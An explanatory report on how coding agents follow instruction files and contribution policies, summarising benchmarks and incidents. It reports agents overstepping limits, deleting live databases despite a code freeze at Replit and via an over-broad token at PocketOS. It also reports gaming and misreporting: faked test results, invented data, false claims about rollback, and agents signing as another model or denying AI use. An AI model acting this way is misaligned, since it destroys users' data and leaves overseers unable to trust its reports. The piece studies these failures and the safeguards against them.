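Rules on the same subject can differ between projects. For example, one project requires camelCase for method names, while another requires snake_case for file names. The researchers therefore had a second model, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, write a separate script for each instruction. Each script reads the changed files before and after a commit, along with the commit message and branch name, and reports whether the commit followed the instruction.

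For each instruction, the model wrote ten candidate scripts and ten tests. Each test was a pair of invented commits, one that followed the instruction and one that broke it. For the library's logging rule, one commit might record an error with `log_event()` and the other with `print()`. A script passed a test if it judged both commits correctly.

The model could also misread an instruction when it wrote the tests, so the researchers looked for agreement between scripts. They accepted a script if it passed at least two of the ten tests and at least one other script passed 60% or more of the same tests. They had first wanted scripts to agree on every test, but this almost never happened in a pilot.

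This is a low threshold, since a script could fail eight of its ten tests and still be accepted if a second script passed the same two. Most accepted scripts had more support. All ten scripts agreed in 825 cases, and only the minimum of two agreed in 589. The team accepted no script for 2,429 instructions, usually because no candidate passed two tests or because no second script agreed with the best one. It accepted a script for 48.5% of security instructions, compared with 75.6% of configuration instructions.

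The team ran each script only on commits that changed a type of file found in the script's tests. A script for a Python rule, for example, has nothing to check in a commit that changes only a settings file. Half of the accepted scripts had no such commit to check. The other 2,053 produced 18,594 verdicts.

### All or nothing

Agents followed 1,116 of the 2,053 instructions in every relevant commit and 766 in none. Only 171 fell in between.

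The evidence for each instruction is limited. The median instruction had three relevant commits, and 540 instructions had just one, which can only give a score of 0% or 100%. But small samples can't fully explain why so many scores are at the extremes. If agents had an independent 60% chance of following any instruction in any commit, an instruction with three relevant commits would have an extreme score 28% of the time, and one with five would have an extreme score less than 9% of the time. Among the 819 instructions with at least five relevant commits, 86.2% had extreme scores.

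Commits to the same project aren't independent, though. The scripts read each changed file in full, including lines the agent never touched. If a file in the library's code contains an old `print()`, every later commit to that file counts as breaking the logging rule, even if the agent always uses `log_event()`. A faulty script can also return the same result every time. Either problem would produce an all-or-nothing pattern whatever the agents did.

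Giving each commit a single verdict can also hide partial adherence. McMillan found that agents under controlled conditions put the marker on roughly two-thirds of functions. A script that required the marker on every function would fail most large commits, so an instruction that agents mostly followed could score near zero. Voria and colleagues liken adherence to a switch rather than a dial. That describes their verdicts well, but the agents themselves may be less consistent.

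### Differences between subjects and agents

| Subject | Instructions checked | Mean adherence |
|---|---|---|
| Build and run | 62 | 69.9% |
| Implementation details | 1,022 | 63.6% |
| Documentation | 340 | 60.2% |
| Configuration and environment | 99 | 56.3% |
| Testing | 270 | 49.2% |
| Architecture | 40 | 38.2% |
| Development process | 50 | 34.0% |

The researchers repeated their comparisons on two stricter samples, one limited to instructions with at least three relevant commits and the other to those with at least five. The one difference between instruction topics that remained in both samples was that agents followed instructions on implementation details more often than instructions on testing.

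In the full sample, agents also followed development-process rules, such as those on commit messages and branches, significantly less often than rules on implementation, documentation, or building and running. None of these differences remained significant in the stricter samples, but those contained only 14 and 7 development-process instructions, too few to establish much. Mean adherence to these instructions was even lower than in the full sample, so the gap may well be real.

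The low figure for testing could be partly due to how agents split their work across commits. At least half of the commits changed no more than one file. An agent that fixes a bug in one commit and adds the test in the next has followed the library's file by the time a colleague reviews the pull request, but a script that checks each commit for a test would fail the first one. The team did not check whole pull requests, so how often this happened is unknown.

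Copilot followed its instructions 66.0% of the time on average, Claude Code 52.2% and Codex 51.2%. Copilot's lead over Claude Code held in both stricter samples, but its lead over Codex did not, and the strictest sample had only 22 instructions for Codex. It would be a mistake to choose a tool based on these results, because the researchers did not adjust for differences in the content of each agent's files, the languages or the projects. They describe the result as an association. Their two source datasets also date from 2025, so they provide little evidence about the agents that developers use now.

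### How far to trust the scripts

One of the researchers read 94 of the accepted scripts and judged that 67 (71.3%) correctly implemented the instruction. The most common fault was mistaking an example for the rule. Suppose the library's file said "record errors with `log_event()`, for example `log_event("login_failed")`". A faulty script might require the text `login_failed` in every commit, so agents that correctly logged a different error would fail. Hard-coded examples like this make measured adherence too low.

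Other scripts make the measured compliance rate too high. When a commit contains nothing relevant to the instruction, 62.3% of the accepted scripts still mark it as followed. The team restricted the scripts to matching file types to prevent this, but files of the same type can be unrelated to the instruction. For example, a rule about Python code in `accounts/` would count as followed when an agent edits the calendar's Python code.

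The true average could be above or below 59.8%, because the scripts err in both directions. They count some irrelevant commits as successes, which hides non-adherence, while hard-coded examples have the opposite effect. Voria and colleagues acknowledge that they can't work out the net effect. In their discussion, however, they argue that true non-adherence can only be higher than they measured, which accounts only for the irrelevant commits.

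The average also can't show how much of the adherence is due to the instruction file, since an agent may use camelCase because most JavaScript does. Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Rule Taxonomy and Evolution in AI IDEs*, provide a baseline for a small sample. They took 160 rules that developers had added or changed in projects built with Cursor and similar editors, and had a Gemini model judge adherence in up to five commits before each change and up to five after it. Average adherence rose from 49.14% to 72.13%. They told the model to consider only added lines, so old code should not have affected the verdicts.

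If nearly half of the work already conformed before the rule existed, many instructions that agents "always" follow probably describe what they would have done anyway. The rise of 23 points is consistent with the rules having an effect. But a team that adopts a new package manager may write the rule and switch the project over in the same week, and adherence would then rise even if no agent read the file. This is plausible for rules on dependencies, where adherence rose the most, from 33% to 98%. Adherence to code style rules rose only seven points, from 70%.

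### What "never followed" can mean

Some of the 766 instructions with a score of zero are surely rules that agents ignore, as the missing `@tracked` markers suggest. Rewording those rules or enforcing them with a tool might help. Other zeros may have different causes, which rewording would not fix.

Faulty scripts are one reason for the zeros. If the scripts for these 766 instructions were wrong as often as those in the spot check, about 220 of the zeros would come from faulty scripts. The real number is probably higher, because an overly strict script is more likely to produce a zero than a perfect score.

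Code can also break a rule because it is older than the rule. In *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?*, Ghimire and Damian (2026) examined 184 rules about which parts of a program may use which other parts or outside libraries. They confirmed that the code already broke 33 of these rules when they were written. In 26 of those cases, all of the offending code was older than the project's first instruction file. One file forbids importing a standard Go package in business code that already imported it in 107 places. Several other rules describe a library that the team is gradually replacing, so they are goals, though often not labeled as such.

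Ghimire and Damian then looked only at new violations. Of 7,480 later commits to code that the rules cover, 14 added a forbidden import. Five of those 14 commits were among the 1,728 with traces of an agent. That is a higher rate than for the other commits, but with so few cases the difference could easily be chance.

This seems inconsistent with the Voria study, where adherence to architecture instructions was 38.2% and the median was zero. One reason for the difference is that most commits add no imports, so avoiding a forbidden one is easy. The two studies also cover different rules. But a script that reads whole files would count an existing import as a violation by any agent that edited one of those Go files. The results would then show the rule as never followed, although no agent had broken it.

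A rule can also be obsolete. *Context Rot in AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026) reports that 23.0% of 356 repositories have instruction files that refer to code that no longer exists. Ghimire and Damian estimate that only 2.2% of the file and folder names in instruction files are wrong. When code moves, developers or their agents correct 61% of the outdated names, mostly in the commit that moves the code. Those they miss can last a long time. In one project in *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (2026), an outdated line about where to find a piece of code remained through 13 later edits to the file.

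Obsolete conventions are harder to spot than wrong file names. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* gives the example "Use print() for progress messages", which is worded as an instruction but describes the code as it was when somebody wrote the line. If the team has since moved to a logging library, an agent that matches the newer code breaks the written rule but does what the team wants. Agents in that study usually obeyed the outdated file, however, so obsolete conventions probably account for fewer of the zeros than old code and bad scripts do.

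None of these studies shows how many of the 766 zeros are due to each possible cause. Finding out would require reading each instruction alongside the code and the commits. A developer should do the same before rewriting a rule that agents seem to ignore.

### What the finished work can't show

Only 13.8% of the candidate instructions ended in a measurement, but more of them could be checked. A better model might have written working scripts for more of the instructions, and a longer period would have supplied more relevant commits. But the instructions that failed any of the three criteria were dropped because of what developers wrote. At least one criterion ruled out 56% of the candidates by the model's count and 72% by the human reading.

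The researchers tried to leave out plain descriptions of the project, so the checkable share of a whole file is even smaller. According to *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents*, descriptions make up 29.8% of the statements in an average repository's files, and rules make up 52.6%. Even perfect scripts therefore couldn't check most of what these files say from the finished work.

Much of what developers ask for cannot be checked from the code. The same census found rules on workflow in 85.4% of repositories and rules on the agent's own behaviour in 79.3%. For example, a reader cannot tell from the code whether the agent followed an instruction to ask clarifying questions.

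For some of these rules, a team can check the result instead of the action. If the library's developers want code that passes `make lint`, they can run `make lint` on the commit themselves, whether or not the agent did. For other rules, the team has to monitor the agent as it works. *ContextCov* (2026) describes a tool that turns an instruction file into automatic checks. The tool reads the source code to check rules about code, and intercepts the agent's actions to check rules about process. Researchers who run the agents themselves can also check both the steps and the output, as in the work on contribution policies discussed next.

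Voria and colleagues advise developers to prefer instructions that somebody can check from the files. That is sensible when the same rule can be worded either way, but as a general policy it would fill instruction files with naming and formatting rules and crowd out expectations that no tool can enforce. In the library's file, for example, a script can confirm that the agent left the `readers` table alone, but it can't check whether the agent realised that the other team needed to hear about the bug.

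## Whether agents find and follow contribution policies

An instruction file is in the agent's context from the start, but a project's other rules often aren't. Open-source projects publish many of their expectations in contributor guides, which cover how to write tests, word commit messages and propose changes. Some guides are files in the repository, such as CONTRIBUTING.md, and others are pages on the project's website. Harnesses don't normally load either kind, so an agent has to find the rules in them before it can follow them.

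In *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?*, Dang, Goh and colleagues (2026) used a benchmark called SWE-CC to measure whether agents find and follow contribution policies. The agents they tested fixed more than 80% of the bugs but broke 43.1% of the policies that applied to their work, even though the task prompt gave the address of the project's guide and told them to read it first.

### A patch that passes every test

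In one of these runs, an agent fixed a bug in Django, a Python web framework. The patch passed the full test suite, but it included a new test with the line `self.assertTrue(all(...))`. Django's contributor documentation requires `assertIs(..., True)` for Booleans, so the test broke the project's rules.

The two commands differ because Python treats many values as true, including the number 1 and any non-empty list. `assertTrue` accepts all of them, while `assertIs(..., True)` accepts only `True`. If a function should return `True` but returns a non-empty list by mistake, only `assertIs` catches the error. People also overlook this difference. In the Django ticket *Use .assertTrue instead of .assertIs(..., True) in the unit testing section*, a reader of Django's tutorial proposed switching to `assertTrue`. The developer Mariusz Felisiak declined, quoting the style guide's rule that tests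 should check "the actual boolean value, not the truthiness of the expression".

The agent's line was harmless because Python's `all()` can only return `True` or `False`. But in the Django forum thread *Clarifying assertIs style guideline*, one contributor who finds `assertIs` less elegant still wants to keep the rule without an exception for such cases, because any exception open to interpretation would give reviewers something to argue about and the strict version has caught real bugs. An agent can't work out a rule like this by checking whether its own line is safe. It has to read the guide or notice what the existing tests do.

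### From guides to checking functions

SWE-CC covers the 12 Python projects in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 SWE-bench tasks. Dang and colleagues used Claude Opus 5 to extract 1,759 separate policies from the projects' contributor documentation, pull request templates and files for coding agents. They kept the 823 that were mandatory, concerned the contributor's own actions and left evidence that a program could inspect.

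The model then wrote a function for each policy, with one part that selects whatever the policy applies to and another that checks whether it complies. Django's policy, for example, is that commit messages should be in the past tense, with a full stop at the end of the subject line. The function for this policy selects every commit the agent made and looks for the full stop. It then checks whether the leading verb ends in "-ed" or appears in a list of 118 irregular forms such as "made" and "wrote". The tense check matched a reader's judgment in 99.6% of 3,661 commits.

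Most functions approximate their policy in ways like this, and only 294 of the 823 check it exactly. Two annotators audited 150 functions and accepted about 87%, weighted by each project's share. Most of the faulty ones also checked work that the policy didn't cover. When the researchers counted only the exact functions, each agent's average moved by less than five percentage points, so the approximations don't explain the main result.

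The functions check only what the agent wrote or changed, so old code doesn't affect them as it did the scripts that checked real commits. They also use the log of the agent's commands to check rules about how the agent works.

For each task, the agent had to fix the bug, update the tests and documentation, make a commit and write a pull request description. Four models attempted all 500 tasks in two harnesses, mini-SWE-agent and OpenHands.

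### Failing to find a rule and failing to apply it

Each agent did every task under two conditions. In the first, the task prompt gave the web address of the contributor guide and told the agent to fetch and read it before starting. In the second, the researchers put the extracted policies in a single file on the agent's machine and told the agent to read it. The agent has to both find and apply the rules in the first condition, but mainly has to apply them in the second.

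| Model and harness | Tried to fetch the guide | Retrieved any policy text | Adherence with web address | Adherence with single file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna, mini-SWE-agent | 50.0% | 13.2% | 51.8% | 67.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, OpenHands | 75.6% | 43.2% | 55.3% | 67.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash, mini-SWE-agent | 10.0% | 0.4% | 53.9% | 65.3% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash, OpenHands | 2.8% | 1.0% | 56.3% | 66.8% |
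| DeepSeek V4 Flash, mini-SWE-agent | 34.8% | 10.6% | 61.3% | 67.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, OpenHands | 51.0% | 31.6% | 63.8% | 71.2% |
| Kimi K2.5, mini-SWE-agent | 3.6% | 0.2% | 55.9% | 56.9% |
| Kimi K2.5, OpenHands | 3.6% | 0.6% | 57.2% | 62.4% |
| Average | 28.9% | 12.6% | 56.9% | 65.7% |

In 71.1% of the runs with a web address, the agent never tried to fetch the guide, despite the instruction. More than half of the attempts failed because the harness cut off the output or the agent mishandled the page's text encoding. The agent got any policy text in only about one in eight of these runs.

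The adherence figures in the first condition therefore mostly reflect what agents do without reading the rules. Agents still followed 56.9% of the policies, since many match ordinary good practice. Models that looked up the policies more often also didn't reliably follow more of them. GPT-5.6 Luna in OpenHands retrieved policy text in 43.2% of its runs but followed slightly fewer policies than Kimi K2.5, which almost never retrieved any.

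The single file raised average adherence by 8.75 percentage points (Dang and colleagues write "8.75%"), removing about a fifth of the violations. Kimi K2.5 in mini-SWE-agent gained only one point, and it opened the file in only 42.6% of its runs. GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini and DeepSeek still broke between 29% and 35% of the applicable policies, even though they opened the file almost every time and received nearly all of it. Finding the rules was an obstacle, but most of the violations remained after the researchers removed it.

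The second condition also made the rules easier to understand, because the file listed short, separate statements instead of pages of prose, so the 8.75 points may overstate the effect of just finding the rules. But the file for matplotlib, a plotting library, had to cover 167 mandatory policies, and Eliav's essay experiment suggests that models struggle to satisfy even 40 rules at once. A shorter list of relevant policies might have helped more.

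Putting the policies in context raised adherence most where agents could not have guessed them. For OpenHands, adherence to commit policies rose from 63.4% to 90.1%, while adherence to language and framework style policies rose only from 84.2% to 85.9%, because agents already wrote mostly conventional Python. No agent's resolve rate changed by more than two points, so following more of the policies didn't noticeably interfere with fixing the bugs.

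### What the 43.1% includes

Thirty-seven of the 823 policies concern AI-assisted contributions, such as Django's requirement to disclose which AI tools a contributor used and for what. These policies apply to nearly every run. Agents given only the web address followed them 15.3% of the time in mini-SWE-agent and 20.6% in OpenHands. A rough calculation from the published rates suggests that these 37 policies accounted for almost two-fifths of the violations in that condition, and that average adherence would have been about 67% without them.

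Agents could not have satisfied some of these policies alone. Eighteen of the 823 functions, most of them in this group, require a person to do something, such as certify that they have read and understood the change. An agent could only stop and ask, or leave the certification blank and tell the developer why. It's reasonable to count the missing certification as a breach, because the project would. But the 43.1% is not the rate at which agents write code in the wrong style.

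Among runs that fixed the bug, 50.3% of the violations came from the agent's steps and the rest from the finished contribution. Dang and colleagues give the example of an agent that doesn't run the test suite before committing, which a reviewer who sees only the patch would miss. However, they also classify rules on disclosing AI use as rules about the process, since the program needs a record of how the agent worked. A maintainer who knows that an agent wrote a patch can see from the pull request that the disclosure is missing. The share of violations that can't be seen in the finished contribution is therefore probably well below half.

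The tasks also test only part of each guide. All 500 are bug fixes, and 304 of the 823 policies did not apply in any of the 8,000 runs. For instance, most of SymPy's policies on special kinds of change describe how to retire an old function, which a bug fix rarely involves. An agent can also raise its score by doing less. In an example from the paper, a one-line commit with no pull request text triggers six policies and satisfies all six, while a fuller submission, which is surely the better contribution, satisfies 23 out of 24.

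### Django and Flask ask for opposite things

An agent can't rely on habits from one project when it works on another. Dang and colleagues found that only 12 of the 823 policies, or 1.5%, were similar to one in a different project. They counted two policies as similar if they shared at least 60% of their combined distinct words, excluding very common words. Two projects can express the same rule in different words, so the measure understates how much they agree. All 12 have rules on testing, for example, and 11 regulate AI-assisted contributions.

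Some policies conflict outright. Django requires an issue number in commit messages, while Flask, another Python web framework, forbids one, according to Dang and colleagues. Under Django's guide *Committing code*, the message for a commit that resolves a ticket should begin with "Fixed #" and the ticket's number. If the commit only relates to a ticket, the reference begins with "Refs". Django uses the "Fixed" format because its ticket system reads the message and closes the ticket automatically, so an agent that followed Flask's rule in Django would leave the ticket open.

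Flask has also changed where contributors should put "Fixes #123". In an older edition of its guide, the text belonged in the commit message, but in a later edition it belongs in the pull request description. A model that learnt the older rule in training could confidently apply it and be wrong, and nothing in the code would reveal the mistake.

### Gathering the rules with their conditions

*Acquiring and Verifying Repository Norms for Coding Agents* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents RepoNorm, a system that reads a repository before any task begins and collects its norms, including conventions that appear only in the code. It records where each norm applies, under what condition and with what exceptions. It then sorts the norms by folder and file, so that an agent about to change a file can look up the norms for that file.

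In one of their cases, an agent without this help added an option to a function in Jinja, a Python library for generating web pages. Jinja requires every code change to come with tests, updated documentation and a changelog entry. The agent wrote tests and updated the description beside the code, including a note on which version had changed, and the patch passed all 171 functional checks. It never touched the changelog, CHANGES.rst, which the task description hadn't mentioned. The neighbouring code contains examples of tests and version notes, but an agent has little reason to open the changelog while changing a function.

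He et al. tested three models on 121 tasks from six Python projects. Without RepoNorm, the models met between 25% and 34% of the norms on matters such as tests, documentation, changelogs and style. With it, they met between 33% and 49%. The reported improvements of 32% to 45% are relative to the low starting figures. Compliance with norms on how the software behaves barely changed, because agents already met 88% to 96% of them just by doing the task.

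In a separate condition, the same models received a generated description of the codebase, which made no consistent difference to whether they followed these contribution norms. This fits the ETH Zurich finding that overviews of the code do little to help an agent. A list of obligations helps more, but not enough for a maintainer to accept the work unchanged. Even with RepoNorm, the best model produced only ten solutions out of 121 that passed the functional tests and every applicable norm check, compared with four without it.

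### Rules on AI contributions

Maintainers' reasons for the AI rules that agents broke so often in SWE-CC have little to do with the code itself. *To Ban or not to Ban?* (Yang, He and Zhou, 2026) studied the rules of 67 open-source projects and the discussions behind them. Many maintainers complain that AI has made patches easy to produce but no easier to review. Others worry that nobody can establish who holds the copyright in generated code. Fourteen projects mainly aim to keep AI-generated work out, 40 accept it under special conditions, and 13 apply the same quality standards to all contributions. The study only included projects that already had such rules, so these numbers don't show how common bans are.

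The same team then built RepoComplianceBench, which they describe in *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (Yang, He and Zhou, 2026). They collected 455 norms from 102 communities and sorted the ones they would test into four kinds. The examples here come from their earlier study:

- Refuse: the project does not accept AI contributions. QEMU, a program that emulates computers, declines anything believed to derive from AI-generated content.
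- Disclose: the contributor must state that they used AI. llama.cpp, a program for running language models, requires this for all AI use.
- Verify: the contributor must run certain checks. Kornia, a computer vision library, wants the log of a local test run pasted into the pull request.
- Hand off: a person must perform a particular step. JabRef, a reference manager, forbids agents to automate the submission of code changes.

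The benchmark has 106 real issues from 49 repositories, and each issue was chosen to test one rule. An agent received the issue and the code as it stood before the fix, and had to produce commits and a pull request description. A program checked the observable facts, and a language model judged the rest, such as whether the agent had refused because of the policy. The model had to cite evidence from the run.

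The researchers first ran the tasks with the repository unchanged. They repeated them with a one-sentence reminder in AGENTS.md that the project had an AI policy, and again with the exact rule quoted there. For the runs without a reminder in which the agent had broken a rule, they then sent the agent one message that named the rule and asked it to fix its submission. The last row for each kind of rule shows overall adherence after that correction.

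| Rule and condition | DeepSeek-V4-Pro (OpenCode) | GPT-5.3-Codex (Codex) | GPT-5.5 (Codex) | Sonnet 4.6 (Claude Code) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse, unprompted | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Refuse, rule quoted | 0% | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| Refuse, after correction | 13% | 7% | 0% | 23% |
| Disclose, unprompted | 23% | 17% | 40% | 37% |
| Disclose, rule quoted | 20% | 60% | 76% | 77% |
| Disclose, after correction | 81% | 55% | 96% | 97% |
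| Verify, unprompted | 54% | 4% | 92% | 42% |
| Verify, rule quoted | 46% | 8% | 92% | 42% |
| Verify, after correction | 97% | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| Hand off, unprompted | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Hand off, after correction | 33% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Unprompted agents opened the relevant policy file in only 12 of 347 runs (3.5%), excluding cases where the harness had already loaded the rule. Agents in SWE-CC tried to fetch the guide in 28.9% of runs, but they had been explicitly told to. GPT-5.5's 92% on verification therefore comes from a habit of running tests, which happens to satisfy the rule.

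Quoting the rule removed the need to find it, and disclosure rose sharply for three of the four agents, but verification barely changed. According to the abstract, reminders and quotations improved both, but in the results only the correction improved verification. GPT-5.3-Codex ran the required checks in 8% of runs with the rule in its context, but it ran them every time after a message told it that it hadn't. A correction identifies a specific omission after the agent has finished everything else. In practice, a hook or a bot could send such a message, although in this experiment it came from a judge that already had information about which rule the agent had broken.

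Some disclosures were false. GPT-5.3-Codex and DeepSeek sometimes signed their pull requests as "Claude", and some agents ticked a box in the template stating that the contributor had used no AI. This is why GPT-5.3-Codex reached only 55% after correction. Yang and colleagues suggest that the harness should fill in the agent's identity, since it already has that information.

### Why agents don't refuse

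Agents went ahead in almost every repository that banned AI contributions. When the researchers told GPT-5.5 about the ban and asked it to withdraw its contribution, it kept the contribution in all 30 cases. Yang and colleagues conclude that agents accept instructions to extend their work but not to undo it. This fits how agents responded to corrections, but it doesn't explain why three of the four agents never refused in the runs with the quoted rule, when they had no work to undo yet.

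Alternatively, the agent may have put the developer's request for a fix and a pull request above the file, in line with the ranking on the AGENTS.md website. That ranking makes sense for a team that wrote the file and can waive its own rules, but a developer who wants to contribute to QEMU has no authority to waive QEMU's ban. Neither the file format nor the harness distinguishes conventions the developer may set aside from conditions someone else has imposed.

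The benchmark also defines refusal strictly, counting a prepared pull request as a submission even though nothing leaves the test environment. An agent that fixed the bug for the developer's own use and warned them not to submit the patch would arguably have respected the ban, but it would probably have counted as a violation. The strict standard can't explain the results for the corrections, where the agents were explicitly asked to withdraw.

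The exact rates are uncertain because the samples are small. No refusals in 30 runs is consistent with a true refusal rate of up to 11.6%, and the handoff results come from nine or ten runs per agent. The two Codex models differed by only two withdrawals in 30, which is weak evidence for Yang and colleagues' suggestion that stronger models are more stubborn. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models, which might behave differently.

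For now, Yang and colleagues advise projects that want their AI bans followed to enforce them outside the agent, with a required human review, an automated check that blocks the merge, or a bot that closes pull requests written by AI. The bot is the weakest option because it depends on identifying which pull requests an agent wrote, and without prompting, agents disclosed this truthfully in at most 40% of runs.

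## A forbidden action taken anyway: the Replit code freeze of July 2025

The agents that ignored bans on AI contributions worked in a test environment, so nothing they prepared reached the projects. In July 2025, an agent on the platform Replit deleted a company's live data after its user told it to stop making changes. Dang and colleagues cite the incident as a reason to check what agents do while they work as well as what they submit. One incident can't show how often agents break such rules, but this prohibition existed only as text, and Replit responded by building safeguards that don't depend on the model reading instructions.

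### What happened

Replit lets people build and run software on its website by describing what they want to an agent. Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for people who run software businesses, tried it for 12 days and posted about it as he went. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) quotes an early post in which he said he had spent $607.70 beyond his subscription and was "not even mad about it". He soon complained that the agent covered up bugs with invented data and reports.

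The app was a front end for a database of business contacts, according to a Fast Company article quoted in the blog post *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*. Lemkin told the agent to freeze the code, and when he returned to the project the records were gone. He announced this on X on 18 July, the date also given on the AI Incident Database's *Replit* page. But his post, reproduced in Geeks Around Globe's *Replit AI Agent Deleted a Company’s Live Database*, describes the previous day, so the deletion probably happened on 17 July or overnight. In the same post he complains that Replit had been "constantly ignoring code freezes", so he already had evidence that telling the agent to stop did not reliably stop it.

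The deleted records covered 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze*, though these figures come from the agent's messages. The agent also told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database, so he could not restore it. On 19 July he reported that Replit's rollback function, which returns a project to an earlier saved state, had worked after all. The Stack points out that Replit's documentation already listed database changes as reversible by rollback.

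Lemkin kept using Replit and tried another freeze on 20 July. By his account, the agent broke it in their first exchange of the day, and he concluded that there was "no way to enforce a code freeze" in such apps. That conclusion and Replit's later fixes suggest that the original freeze was only an instruction, though Fortune (2025) makes it sound like a setting that locks the software, calling it "a protective measure intended to prevent any changes to production systems".

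### Chat, a file or both

The reports largely agree on the wording of the prohibition. The agent was to make no more changes "without explicit permission" and to show every proposed change first. It is less clear where Lemkin wrote this. Fast Company reports that he told the agent to freeze the code, and a report in the AI Incident Database mentions several freeze instructions and requests to ask first, which suggests he gave them in chat. Only Analytics India Magazine's *Replit AI Deletes the Company’s Entire Database and Lies About it* mentions a file, reporting Lemkin's complaint that the agent had ignored "a clear directive file" containing the sentence about permission.

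That file may have been replit.md, Replit's equivalent of AGENTS.md. According to Replit's documentation, the agent creates replit.md in the project's root folder and reads it when processing a request. But the magazine doesn't name the file, and no other known report mentions one. The prohibition was therefore almost certainly in the chat, and may also have been in replit.md.

The difference would matter mainly in a long session, because a harness can reload a file after the early messages have dropped out of the context. However, in *Replit.md fundamental issue*, a user on Replit's forum complains that the agent keeps updating replit.md and could drift from the user's instructions.

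Lemkin's remark that he told the agent "eleven times in ALL CAPS" not to do something probably isn't about the freeze. In The Register's account, the remark follows his complaint that the agent had filled a database with 4,000 fictional people.

### The agent's explanation

When Lemkin asked what had happened, the agent wrote that it had "panicked" at an empty database, run a command without permission and violated his trust. At his request, it also rated the severity of its actions at 95 out of 100.

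This text is poor evidence of why the agent ran the command. A language model answers a question about its motives the same way it answers any other question, by generating text that fits the context. Lemkin's question already contained much of the answer: "So you deleted our entire database without permission during a code and action freeze?"

Some of the agent's other statements were unreliable too. It was wrong about the rollback, and its claim to have destroyed "months of work" doesn't fit a nine-day-old project, unless it meant the work of collecting the contacts. *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It* (Athrappully, 2025) reports that Lemkin also asked the agent for an apology letter and found it "full of half truths". He later told Fortune that he should have challenged the agent when it reported the deletion.

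Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, confirmed the deletion that the agent had reported. He wrote on 20 July that the agent, while working in development, had "deleted data from the production database", meaning the live one. The agent may have treated the freeze as a rule about code and the command that deleted the data as a repair, or the freeze may have had no influence on its output at that point. The log of its commands and the exact contents of its context could help show which explanation is right. Masad promised a postmortem, but no published version is known.

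### What Replit changed

Masad announced that Replit had begun automatically separating development databases from production databases to prevent such deletions "categorically". An agent working on new code would then be unable to reach the live data. NDTV reports that Replit was also working on staging environments, which are copies of an app used for a last check before release. For code freezes, Masad promised a planning or chat-only mode in which users could discuss the project with the agent without risking the code.

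He also mentioned a one-click restore from backups, which limits the damage from a deletion but doesn't prevent it. Only one of the reported changes, requiring the agent to consult Replit's internal documentation, relies on the model reading something. That requirement might have prevented the wrong advice about rollbacks.

### PocketOS, April 2026

A similar deletion in April 2026 involved written project rules more clearly. PocketOS, which supplies software to car rental companies, was using Cursor with Claude Opus 4.6. According to Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously*, the agent was working in a staging environment when it had a credentials problem and tried to fix it alone. It used an access token that PocketOS had intended for a limited purpose but that gave broad rights at Railway, the company's cloud host. A single request to Railway deleted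 the live data and its backups, which were on the same storage volume.

The deletion took nine seconds and erased an estimated three months of PocketOS's data, according to HotHardware's *Claude AI Agent Confesses to Wiping a Company's Entire Database*. The founder, Jer Crane, wrote that the rules the agent listed afterwards were consistent with Cursor's system prompt and "our project rules for this codebase".

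But the prohibition quoted in the report is against "destructive/irreversible git commands". Git manages the history of the code, and the agent deleted the data through the host's interface. A colleague would surely have extended the rule to a customer database, although its literal wording didn't cover one. Crane's statement is good evidence that the project had rules against reckless actions, but weaker evidence that one of them explicitly prohibited this action.

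### What each mechanism can catch

In July 2026, another agent destroyed live data with a command that looks harmless. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026) recounts the incident from the developer's Reddit post. The developer had connected Claude Opus 5 to the live database of a personal website and let it run commands unsupervised. The agent ran `prisma migrate diff`, which compares two versions of a database's structure. Prisma uses a scratch database for this comparison and wipes it first, but the agent had given it the address of the live database, so Prisma reset all 22 tables. The developer could restore most of the content from backups and other sources.

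A permission setting makes the harness compare each requested command with a list, then run it, refuse it or ask the developer. This works well for a command with one obvious purpose, such as `git push`. But a list that blocked `drop` and `truncate`, the standard database commands for deleting and emptying tables, would have let `prisma migrate diff` through. The developer could have made the harness ask before every command, but would then have had to spot the wrong address in one long command among many.

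A hook can inspect a command before the harness runs it. A hook that refused any command containing the live database's address would have blocked this one. It would have missed the command if Prisma had read the address from a settings file instead.

Linters and automated tests mostly check an agent's code, so they wouldn't catch a dangerous command typed into a terminal. They also can't restore a deleted table. Tests can even do damage if they run against live data, and Lemkin found that Replit couldn't guarantee that running a test wouldn't delete a database. He also complained that the agent had reported passing tests that hadn't passed. A team can avoid relying on such reports by running the tests on a separate server and reading the results there.

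With separate credentials, the agent gets a password for the development database but not the live one. The Prisma command to wipe the live database would then have failed with an error, whatever the command was called and however the agent had passed the address. But this protection depends on what the credential permits. PocketOS believed its token was limited, yet the agent was able to use it.

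Developers can also protect the data itself. In early 2026, Claude Code ran a command that destroyed the infrastructure of two websites and 2.5 years of records. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Code deletes developers' production setup, including its database and snapshots* mentions no written rule against the command. Amazon's support staff helped the owner, Alexey Grigorev, restore the data within about a day. He then turned on delete protection, a hosting-service setting that blocks deletions until someone switches it off, and now runs destructive steps himself.

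### One rule as a sentence and as a missing password

The developers of the library's booking website could state the same rule in two ways:

```
# In AGENTS.md
- Never change the production database.

# In the settings on the agent's machine
DATABASE_URL=postgres://agent:dev-password@dev-db/library
# This machine holds no password for the production database.
```

The sentence works only if the model has it in context, recognises which address belongs to the production database, and realises that a given command would change that database. The model must then put the rule ahead of finishing the task, and do all of this again for every command. The Prisma agent apparently misjudged what its command would do to the database at that address. When the password is missing, a mistake at any of these points produces an error message and leaves the live data intact.

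The makers' documentation doesn't guarantee that the agent will follow the sentence. Replit describes replit.md as a way to help the agent "understand your preferences, project structure, and coding style", and Anthropic calls the instructions in CLAUDE.md "advisory".

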